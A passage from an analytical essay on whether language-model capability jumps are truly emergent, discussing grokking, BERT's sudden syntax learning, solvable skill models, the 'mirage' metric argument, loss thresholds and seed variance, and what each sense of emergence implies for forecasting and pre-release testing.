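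Training may in effect have programmed a language model to add, whereas nobody put the order of a crystal into its atoms. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell therefore hold that good performance is never enough to establish emergence in a "knowledge-in" system such as a language model. They say researchers must describe both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale property, and show how the two connect. Biologists can do this for a flock of birds, in which each bird keeps its distance from the others, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group.

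One reply comes from biology. In an *Appendix* to the 2022 essay, Steinhardt calls biology the physical science most like machine learning, because evolution and training both put simple parts together in complicated ways. Haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because its uptake varies with the surrounding oxygen in a way that a small molecule's couldn't. Evolution selected haemoglobin for this ability, but the ability still depends on the molecule's size. But Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell already accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence. They ask for the kind of evidence that biologists have about haemoglobin, whose structure is known.

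A better reply starts from the GPT-3 experiment. Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on the same amount of text from the same sources, so the models that failed at three-digit sums had about the same information to learn from as the one that got most of them right. The text alone can't explain the difference, so size must have contributed, as it does in a crystal. This is a good answer to the suggestion that training simply programmed the ability, but it doesn't show that the larger network has a new kind of organisation. The larger network might just have absorbed more of the same text, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to tell which explanation is right.

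Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell find one such result persuasive. It concerns double descent, in which the error of some image-recognition networks on new data falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow. They don't count double descent itself as emergence, since simple regression can produce it too. But Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard found that at the peak in the error, the statistical pattern of the network's weights also changes in kind, from an exponential to a scale-free distribution.

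### Grokking

The physics comparison has had its best results with small networks that learn modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. With $p$ hours, there are $p^2$ possible pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest.

Steinhardt describes experiments by Alethea Power and colleagues in which networks got every training example right after about 1,000 steps, but almost none of the examples left out of training. Accuracy on those examples began to climb only around step 100,000 and was nearly perfect by step 1,000,000.

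Zhao explains how a network can fit the training sums in two ways. It can store them one by one, or it can use the geometry of the clock. If a number $a$ corresponds to turning a hand through the angle $2\pi k a/p$, for some whole number $k$, then

$$e^{2\pi i k (a+b)/p} = e^{2\pi i k a/p}\; e^{2\pi i k b/p}$$

so turning by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the right answer for every pair, including pairs the network never saw. Neel Nanda and colleagues tracked this circular structure inside networks and found that it grows gradually during the long plateau, well before test accuracy jumps. A common explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the training sums are all correct, the penalty keeps pushing the network towards smaller weights, and one shared rule can need less weight than a long list of stored answers. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) supports part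 of this story by identifying the overall size of the weights as a single controlling quantity with a causal effect on the length of the delay.

Grokking is therefore good evidence that something new can form in a network, since a working method for addition replaces memorized answers. It also shows that the method can form slowly while the test score stays flat.

Whether it is a phase transition in the physicist's sense is a further question, and Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested it directly. They kept the network fixed and used $p$ as the size of the system. Their controlling quantity was the fraction $f$ of all sums used for training. As an order parameter they took

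$$m = \log\frac{\text{variance in the five strongest directions of internal activity}}{\text{variance in all other directions}}$$

which is 0 if the two shares are equal and about 1.4 if the five directions carry 80 percent. It uses sums the network wasn't trained on and doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. They trained networks for 13 primes and 10 training fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination, and then ran a finer sweep with six primes up to 397. At $p = 397$ there are 157,609 possible sums, and 40 percent of them is about 63,000.

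The change in $m$ became steeper as $p$ grew. Bi and colleagues then calculated a standard statistic from physics,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

where the brackets average over the random starts. At a true transition point $U$ doesn't depend on size, so the curves for different sizes should cross there. They crossed near $f = 0.39$ in the first sweep and near 0.42 in the second. The variation between random starts also peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with $p$. A curve that grows without limit fitted the peaks far better than one that levels off, with a likelihood ratio of more than 4,000 in the second sweep.

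This is much stronger evidence than a steep graph, because each step could have failed. But Bi and colleagues compared only one levelling-off curve, and their estimate of the critical fraction moved between sweeps, though neither sweep showed a significant drift. They also warn that a network of fixed width might run out of capacity if $p$ became much larger, so the limit of infinite $p$ isn't straightforward. They measured networks at the end of training, so the transition they found concerns how much data a network needs to become organised, not the sudden late improvement that gave grokking its name. Finally, they varied the size of the task rather than the number of parameters, because varying the parameters would have changed the kind of system, so their result doesn't cover the jump between GPT-3 models.

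Researchers also disagree about the type of transition. Two phases can exist side by side in a first-order transition, such as boiling, and the order parameter jumps, whereas in a continuous transition, such as iron losing its magnetism, it falls to zero without jumping. Noa Rubin and colleagues derived a first-order transition for a simplified network, while Bi and colleagues found signs of both types and left the question open.

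*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures bursts in the gradients that drive training, at eight system sizes. The largest bursts grow with system size $N$ roughly as $N^D$, and $D$ rises from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after it. In a system ten times as large, the largest bursts are about 8 times as large before grokking and 16 times as large after it. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports similar behaviour in both kinds of network. But $D$ changes continuously during training, so "phase transition" here means a gradual change from one regime to another.

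### The sudden acquisition of syntax

Modular addition is far from ordinary language. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. As they trained it on books and Wikipedia, they tracked whether parts of the network called attention heads came to link each word with the word it depends on grammatically, as "long" depends on "letter" in "Anna read a long letter". They also tracked the model's score on BLiMP, a test that presents pairs of sentences and counts how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

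The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in every run. The grammatical links appeared abruptly at the start of the fall, and the BLiMP score began to rise soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues found the same sudden changes with continuous measures, so scoring answers only as right or wrong didn't create them.

They then interfered with training by penalising attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

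| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Links penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Links rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Links penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sudden change clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the links are necessary for the grammatical abilities. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the penalised model kept about 17 of the normal model's 24 points above chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages the network from attending to words that carry useful information, which could lower its score whatever role the links play as a structure. Still, this is one of the few studies of capability jumps that both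 connect a sudden change inside a language model to a sudden change in what it can do and intervene on the first to see what happens to the second.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell cite this work as a possible case of emergence through scaling, and compare it with a flock that forms once there are enough birds. The comparison is loose because the networks were all the same size and only the amount of training increased. Chen and colleagues locate each change at the point where a curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, so the evidence is the sharpness of the bends and their order.

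### Models in which the jump can be calculated

Some theorists have built learning problems simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, use sparse parity. The input is a string of 32 zeros and ones, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. The task has five versions, each with its own three positions, and a label shows which version applies. Each version counts as a skill, and the $k$-th skill appears in the data with frequency $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-1.6}$.

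In the simplified model, the strength $R_k$ of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. When both are small, each slows the other's growth, and as they grow they speed each other up. With unlimited data the result is an S-shaped curve,

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

where $T$ is training time, $S$ is the full strength of the skill and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If all skills start equally weak, the time to reach half strength is proportional to $1/p_k$. The second skill therefore takes about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. With many skills, the total loss averages over many such curves and falls smoothly as a power of time. A smooth scaling law and abrupt individual skills can thus come from the same equation, which gives a precise form to the point Ganguli and colleagues made about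 averages.

Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a real two-layer network learning a single skill. With that constant, the formula predicted when each of the five skills would appear in a network learning all of them. They obtained similar results for the amount of data and the number of parameters, and also for training time in a transformer.

The curve is continuous. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 64 percent as long as it takes to reach the halfway point from the start. If it starts at a millionth, the climb takes about 32 percent as long. Relative to the time needed to reach halfway, the jump becomes perfectly sharp only as the starting strength approaches zero. For the number of parameters, the jump is built into the simplified model, because a model with $N$ units can hold only the $N$ most common skills.

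Percolation gives a true phase transition. Zhao describes a model in which a network learns separate regularities of a language, and an ability appears when enough of them connect. Think of villages joined by randomly placed roads. If each village has $c$ roads on average, the fraction $G$ of villages in the largest connected region satisfies

$$G = 1 - e^{-cG}$$

when the number of villages is very large. Below $c = 1$ the only solution is zero, so every region is a negligible part of the country. At $c = 1.1$ the largest region already contains about 18 percent of the villages, and at $c = 2$ about 80 percent. Here the controlling quantity $c$ is separate from the number of villages, as temperature is separate from size in a magnet.

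Zhao describes the same separation in a simplified transformer that must infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Theorists let the number of input variables and the number of different rules seen in training go to infinity together, at a fixed ratio. The model memorises the training rules if there are few of them relative to the number of input variables, but learns to handle new rules if there are enough.

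All these models assume the facts that are hardest to find out about GPT-3. Nam and colleagues know exactly which skills there are in their model and how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Nobody has shown which regularities in a language model correspond to the villages, or what would count as a road between them.

### Jumps that theory predicts

A jump that a theory predicts is no longer surprising, even though it is just as sharp. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, the fifth skill appears abruptly, but anyone with the formula and a measurement of the first skill could predict when it would appear.

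Prediction doesn't settle whether the ontological reading is right. In the simplified model, the strength of a skill is the product of two weights, so the formula describes a change inside the model. For the real network, Nam and colleagues measured how closely the output matched the right answers, which doesn't show what changed inside it.

Steinhardt's own example of uranium shows how a sharp change can be predictable from smaller systems. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to $k$ new ones. If $k$ is less than 1, a single starting neutron produces a total of

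$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, which is 10 for $k = 0.9$ and 100 for $k = 0.99$. The total shoots up without warning to anyone who watches only for a chain reaction that sustains itself. But one divided by the total is $1-k$, which falls steadily to zero as the pile grows. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team used neutron counts from the unfinished first reactor to predict roughly which layer of uranium and graphite would set off the reaction. To do the same for three-digit addition, researchers would need a quantity that changes steadily in models that still get nearly every sum wrong.

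## Surprise, prediction and the choice of measure

The start of the chain reaction didn't surprise Fermi's team, because they knew which quantity to plot. On the epistemic reading, capability jumps surprise people only because they lack such knowledge. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave a general version of this idea in 1948, when they held that a property is emergent only relative to a theory and a stock of information.

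### Emergence relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim point out that anyone who calls a property emergent has to specify what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks, but not from the volumes of its molecules. One also has to specify which facts about the parts one may use. If the facts about hydrogen included what it forms with oxygen, nothing about water could be emergent, as in the collapse objection to strong emergence.

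What follows from these facts also depends on the available laws. If someone dips copper and zinc into sulphuric acid and joins them with a wire, a current flows. Nobody could predict this from the properties of copper, zinc and acid without some law about batteries or a more general law of chemistry. Let $G$ be the allowed facts about the parts and their arrangement, and $T$ the theory. A property $W$ of the whole is emergent relative to $T$ and $G$ if

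$$T,\, G \nvdash W$$

Broad's definition has the same form, but he fixed $T$ and $G$ at the most complete knowledge anyone could have of the parts in isolation and in other wholes. Hempel and Oppenheim let them vary, so a property can stop being emergent when someone develops a better theory, as happened with the battery's current even though the battery itself had not changed.

This makes emergence relative but not subjective, because whether $W$ follows from a given $T$ and $G$ is a matter of logic.

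Small language models aren't parts of large ones, so applying the definition to capability jumps extends it slightly. Let $G$ be GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition at the two sizes below the largest, about 1 percent at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion. Let $T$ be the rule that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size. The forecast for 175 billion parameters is then about 35 percent, so the actual score of 80 percent is emergent relative to that rule, though another rule might have forecast it correctly.

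### Scoring without partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from a scaling law for the loss on a single piece of text. If this loss is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one, the probability of getting one piece right is

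$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose an answer has $K$ pieces and counts as correct only if every piece is right. If each piece is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the score is $p^K$. As $p$ rises in equal steps from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the score on five-piece answers rises from 3 to 8, 17, 33 and 59 percent, with nearly half of the rise in the last step. Counting the wrong pieces instead gives about $K(1-p)$, which falls in equal steps.

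Small tests can exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one sum in 10,000 right will usually score zero on a test of 2,000 sums, just like a model that can't add at all. Schaeffer and colleagues name small tests as a second cause of apparent jumps, and testing too few large models as another.

They checked the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. (CSET describes the experiment as three-digit addition.) On long answers, accuracy rose steeply with size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. But they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and rescoring the outputs of the other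 models can't show how performance changes within that range.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92 percent appeared under two of 39 metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice is the right option. This is suggestive, but a metric used for most tasks would show most of the jumps anyway, so the figure should be compared with how often researchers used each metric. Schaeffer and colleagues add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps may appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the factors they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

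They created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, an "ability" to rebuild photographs appeared suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten digits by giving credit only if a network recognised every digit in a set.

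These experiments prove that a metric can turn a smooth improvement into a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Some readers missed this, including the House Science Committee, which, according to CSET, wrote that the work had led to the 2022 paper on emergent abilities being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Quanta Magazine was more careful and reported that other scientists thought the result didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing metrics "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

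### Three-digit addition, digit by digit

Suppose that every answer has three digits and that a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. (In fact about half of the sums in the GPT-3 test have four-digit answers.) The score is then $S = p^3$, so

$$p = S^{1/3}$$

Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent imply that the models got about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters looks like a sudden jump in the original scores but unremarkable in per-digit accuracy. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 23 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 13 points per doubling between the last two, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of size, and more slowly towards the end.

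The smaller models fit this picture less well. They scored below 1 percent, so by the same formula they got fewer than 22 percent of digits right. Size doubles nearly six times between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, so the gain averaged less than 4 points per doubling even if the smallest model got no digits right. The per-digit curve therefore also has a flat part followed by a steep one, although the bend is gentler and comes earlier. A defender of Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly reply that per-digit accuracy is itself all-or-nothing, because the probability a model gives the right digit may rise from 1 to 40 percent while a wrong digit remains more probable. Checking this requires the probabilities, which can't be worked out from the scores.

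A bigger problem is the assumption that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption is false, but say the approximation still matches the published jumps. A failure to carry, for example, can spoil several digits at once. At the extreme, a model might solve some sums completely and guess every digit of the others. The table compares this case with independent digits and gives the full range of per-digit accuracy that each score allows.

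| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if independent | Digits right, if the model solves or guesses | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1% | 22% | 11% | 1–67% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% | 17% | 8–69% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% | 82% | 80–93% |

Per-digit accuracy is lowest if every wrong answer is wrong in all three digits, and highest if every wrong answer has just one wrong digit, so

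$$S \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{S+2}{3}$$

If the model either solves a problem or guesses, its per-digit accuracy jumps almost as sharply as its original scores. We therefore can't infer from those scores alone that per-digit accuracy improved steadily.

Scores on sums of other lengths suggest the simple model is wrong. If the largest GPT-3 got 93 percent of digits right regardless of length, it would score about 86 percent on two-digit answers and 74 percent on four-digit ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 100 percent for two-digit addition and 25.5 percent for four-digit addition. Accuracy falls with length much more than the extra chances for error would explain. The edit distances that Schaeffer and colleagues measured are better evidence than this calculation, because they come from actual outputs and don't depend on treating digit errors as independent.

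### When only the whole answer counts

CSET objects that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in practice, since a model that can almost do a task may be hardly more useful than one that can't do it at all. A key with four of its five notches cut correctly opens the door no better than a blank. So even when a model's underlying ability improves smoothly, its usefulness can jump, and users are right to care about that jump.

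This matters even more for long tasks. Suppose a model has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes about one task in 40,000. At 99 percent per step, it finishes more than one in three. Steady improvement of nine points per step has produced a real change from a useless model to a useful one.

Schaeffer and colleagues can accept all of this, since they say the best metric depends on what people want and recommend continuous metrics mainly for forecasting. The objection shows that a jump can matter a great deal even if it comes from the metric, but it doesn't settle whether the model contains anything new.

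### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pose a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, where they plot scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, tested them repeatedly during training, and added 28 shorter runs with smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

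On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in both languages. Du and colleagues redefine an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their formula, the score above guessing is

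$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ increases as the loss $L$ falls. This helps explain why the size at which an ability appears varies so much. Training on more text lowers a model's loss, so a small model with enough text can cross the same threshold as a larger one with less.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the thresholds disappear under continuous measures. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out jumps in Google's LaMDA models, behaved differently. For one question it is

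$$\sum_{j}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. This score did improve above the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that the improvement had nothing to do with the questions. Imagine a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent. With four options that are equally often correct, its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second looks twice as good, and neither has read the question.

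They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks in question, even though the curve was smooth. This is a strong reply, because a continuous measure can improve smoothly by mixing the ability of interest with something easier, such as learning that all four answer letters are equally common.

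The thresholds are limited evidence, however. Du and colleagues applied continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice exams, not to the word problems. Loss values depend on the training text and on how a program divides it into pieces, so 2.2 has no special meaning for other models. The scores also climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. A shared threshold also makes improvement easier to forecast. If a small model trained for a long time starts to improve at a loss of 2.2, its developers can expect a larger one trained on the same text to start there too.

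### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2024) try to explain away supposedly emergent abilities differently, by attributing them to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without a change to the model's parameters. Some models can follow instructions without examples, but Lu and colleagues think training on instructions has probably taught these models to use in-context learning implicitly.

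In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík replies that a prompt is an integral part of what a network does. Nothing in the pattern of activity at the input marks some numbers as worked examples and others as the question. He concludes that one can't credit the ability to the examples and not to the model.

This argument proves too much, because the content of a prompt clearly affects what a correct answer shows about a model's abilities. If someone typed "the answer is 578" into the prompt, the network's input wouldn't mark that text as special either, but nobody would say that a model that copied the answer could add.

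The GPT-3 results support a better reply. All eight models received the same kind of prompt, but only the larger ones made much use of it, so the examples in the prompt can't explain the difference. The largest model also got about a third of the sums right without examples. If Lu and colleagues are right that in-context learning underlies many abilities, those abilities are no longer emergent relative to a theory that includes it. But this raises the question of whether small models lack in-context learning itself, so the explanation moves the problem from many abilities to one.

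### Forecasts made in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after other researchers had found the jumps. CSET considers this a significant open problem, because a forecaster needs to know the right measure before the large model exists.

Their formula would have done remarkably well on three-digit addition. If $S = e^{-K(N/c)^{\alpha}}$, then

$$-\ln S = K\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

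so the negative logarithm of the score should follow a power law. It is 4.6 at 6.7 billion parameters and 2.5 at 13 billion. Extending the power law through these two points gives 0.24 at 175 billion, which corresponds to a score of 79 percent. The actual score was 80. If the smaller model's true score had been 0.6 or 1.4 percent instead of 1, the forecast would have been about 85 or 72 percent, which is still good.

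This gives some support to the epistemic reading, since a different rule removes most of the surprise. But the forecast was made with hindsight, for one task, using a formula published after the result. The same power law also fails for models below about 4 billion parameters, where it predicts scores worse than blind guessing, so it does not predict when improvement would begin. Someone who had tested only models below that size would have had no trend to extrapolate.

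The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists several later methods that try to get information out of models that nearly always fail. PassUntil has a model retry a problem until it succeeds, which can reveal a success rate of one in 10,000 where an ordinary test would show zero. Another method forecasts a larger model's loss and then converts it into a score. The findings of Du and colleagues suggest why this could work, but the survey warns that the link between loss and performance can break down completely when the test material differs from the training text. Other methods use proxy tasks, which stand in for the task of interest, or fit a formula to the scores.

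People's record at forecasting progress is mixed. CSET describes forecasting competitions that Steinhardt ran with real money. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. These forecasts covered everything that might change in a year, including new training methods, so they provide little evidence about jumps from scale alone.

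### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most graphs of capability jumps show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared models that differ only in the random seed. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

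At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer sums and those that couldn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues could produce a sudden jump by following one seed across sizes and an almost straight line by following another.

Suppose the chance of success at five model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and that successful models score 90 while the others score 0. The average score then rises evenly from 9 to 81. Someone who trains one model per size might well see 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the third size is special. A forecaster needs to estimate the probability of success and the score of a successful model separately, because the average can be a score that no model gets. At a size where the chance of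 success is 60 percent, for example, the average is 54.

Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the highest loss for any single piece of each answer, and the models still fell into two groups. This counts against the view that jumps come only from all-or-nothing scoring. Their results also count against the view that an ability first becomes possible at the size where the jump appears. Successful models first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most models succeeded. Single-layer networks failed on the longer sums however wide they were, though they added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on.

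Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and replaced its final layers with random values. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required form. With 10 percent, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 percent that guessing would give. With more than 20 percent, all of them scored around that level or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached the guessing level with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

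This is a less direct test than training from scratch, and much of the split concerns learning to answer with a letter rather than knowledge of the subject. The same could be true of part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. But their models improved smoothly from the start on RACE, a reading test in a similar multiple-choice format, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

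*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this randomness with events inside the network. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that mattered for the task. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on at each position. The seed determines when this happens, but perhaps only in Bedau's sense that someone would have to run the training to find out.

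### Smooth curves and new procedures

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence that in bigger models the whole is "greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compare ways of scoring models' outputs and don't examine the models' parts, so they don't test this claim. They do give a further reason to doubt Wei and colleagues' inference that the abilities that appear in bigger models are unpredictable.

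A network's score can rise smoothly even as it learns a new procedure. The imaginary network that adds each column but never carries gets only 17 percent of three-digit sums right, but about 68 percent of the digits in the last three places. If it learned to carry, both scores would rise to 100 percent. Partial credit makes the change look smaller, but the network would still have gained a new rule. The rule could also take over gradually, as the circular structure did in the networks that learned to add on a clock, and then even the score on whole answers might rise smoothly.

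A jump can also occur without any new procedure. The networks that rebuilt photographs got a little better with each increase in size, and the jump appeared only because Schaeffer and colleagues set a cutoff for acceptable error. Anyone who looked only at the curves might misjudge both cases.

The work on random seeds suggests a better comparison. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same text and scored the same way, can end up in different clusters. If researchers examine the internals of both and find that only the successful one has a procedure for adding, neither size nor the metric can explain the difference.

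## What each reading permits one to conclude

If researchers made that comparison and found an adding procedure only in the successful network, they would learn something about how that network adds. They still wouldn't know which ability a larger model will gain next, or what to test before releasing it. Calling an ability emergent can help with some of these questions, depending on what the word is taken to mean, but no single meaning helps with all of them.

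### Strong emergence

Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent ability from a model's parameters, even with unlimited calculation. Abilities such as addition aren't strongly emergent in this sense, because a trained network produces its outputs by arithmetic on those parameters. CSET also says that definitions implying impossibility don't apply to deep learning. But people who call an ability emergent sometimes assume the consequences of strong emergence without noticing, so those consequences are still worth stating.

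On this reading, only the first appearance of an ability would be impossible to predict from the parts. Broad allowed that scientists who have seen one instance of an emergent law can use it to predict others. If an ability had appeared at about 10 billion parameters in nine families of models, a developer could reasonably expect the same in a tenth.

If a model's ability were strongly emergent, only testing could reveal it, since no inspection of the parameters would. Investigators could explain it only by a basic law connecting certain arrangements of parameters with the ability, and they would have to accept that law with what Samuel Alexander called "natural piety". A developer who says that nobody can explain a model's behaviour because it is emergent is relying on this meaning, which doesn't fit a trained network. Strong emergence wouldn't imply understanding either, since Broad thought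 that silver chloride, which understands nothing, might have strongly emergent properties.

### Underivability except by simulation

Approximate forecasts may succeed even for abilities that are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, so a developer can't use that label as an excuse for not making one.

The consequences for testing are greater. Running a model on a prompt shows what it does with that prompt, but without a short cut, any conclusion about other prompts is a generalisation from experience. Because OpenAI's researchers drew their 2,000 sums at random, GPT-3's score of 80 percent is probably accurate to within about 2 percentage points for all one million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000.

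A random sample is much worse at finding rare failures. If a model does something harmful on a fraction $q$ of prompts, the probability that $n$ random prompts all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the chance that testers never see the behaviour is 82 percent. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Users also don't choose their prompts at random. CSET points out that an automated search may find a way round a model's safeguards after people have looked for one and failed. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability but generally can't show that it lacks one.

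One could always explain a capability, in a sense, by recording every operation the model performs, but the record would be too long for anyone to learn much from it. Bedau's definition may also cover the order of a shuffled pack of cards, so meeting it may not be evidence that a model understands anything.

### A new higher-level description

A simple description of a network's behaviour lets one predict what it will do with new inputs. Someone who knew that a network adds each column but never carries could predict which sums it would get wrong. They would also know to test it on sums that require carrying, since it would correctly answer all the sums that Baeumel and colleagues used.

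Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss the same problem in terms of performance and competence. A model may do well on a test because similar questions were in its training data, or because a superficial clue gives away the answer. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend carefully controlled tests and experiments on the network's internal workings, and cite an example of each from grammar. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two. In another experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its choice of verb forms got worse.

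Such a description explains the behaviour better than a list of operations does, but it doesn't predict how large a network must be before the description begins to fit. *Large Language Models and Emergence* concedes that nobody has a theory of which tasks require only growth ("more is more") and which require a new internal organisation ("more is different").

This is also the only reading that supplies evidence about understanding. If a model answers questions about a game by using an internal representation of the board, that is a reason to say it understands something about the game, but not a sufficient one, since a pocket calculator also has a simple higher-level description.

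### Surprise relative to present knowledge

When an ability surprises people, they learn that their forecasting method failed. Other people may have had a better method or better information. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. It didn't surprise everybody. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had heard rumours that the proof was coming and hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

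Testers should look for abilities that nobody predicted, in keeping with Steinhardt's warning that future systems will fail in unfamiliar ways, and they should keep looking after release. CSET mentions that models became much better at mathematics when people told them to "think step by step", with no further training. A test that ended before anyone thought of this would have underestimated them. Surprise is a reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't indicate what the explanation is or whether the model understands.

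| Reading | Forecasting | Testing before release | Explaining behaviour | Crediting understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | The first case can't be predicted from the parts, but later cases may follow a pattern | Nothing can replace it | Stops at a basic law | Nothing follows |
| Only simulation reveals it | No exact answer without a run, but estimates may work | Settles only the prompts tried, and the rest is statistics | A full record exists but may be useless | Nothing follows |
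| New higher-level description | Predicts a given network's answers, not the size at which the description begins to fit | Shows where to look for failures | Supplies a usable explanation | Some evidence, if the model uses the variables |
| Surprise | One method failed, and others may not | Look for abilities nobody expected, also after release | Calls for an explanation without supplying one | Nothing follows |

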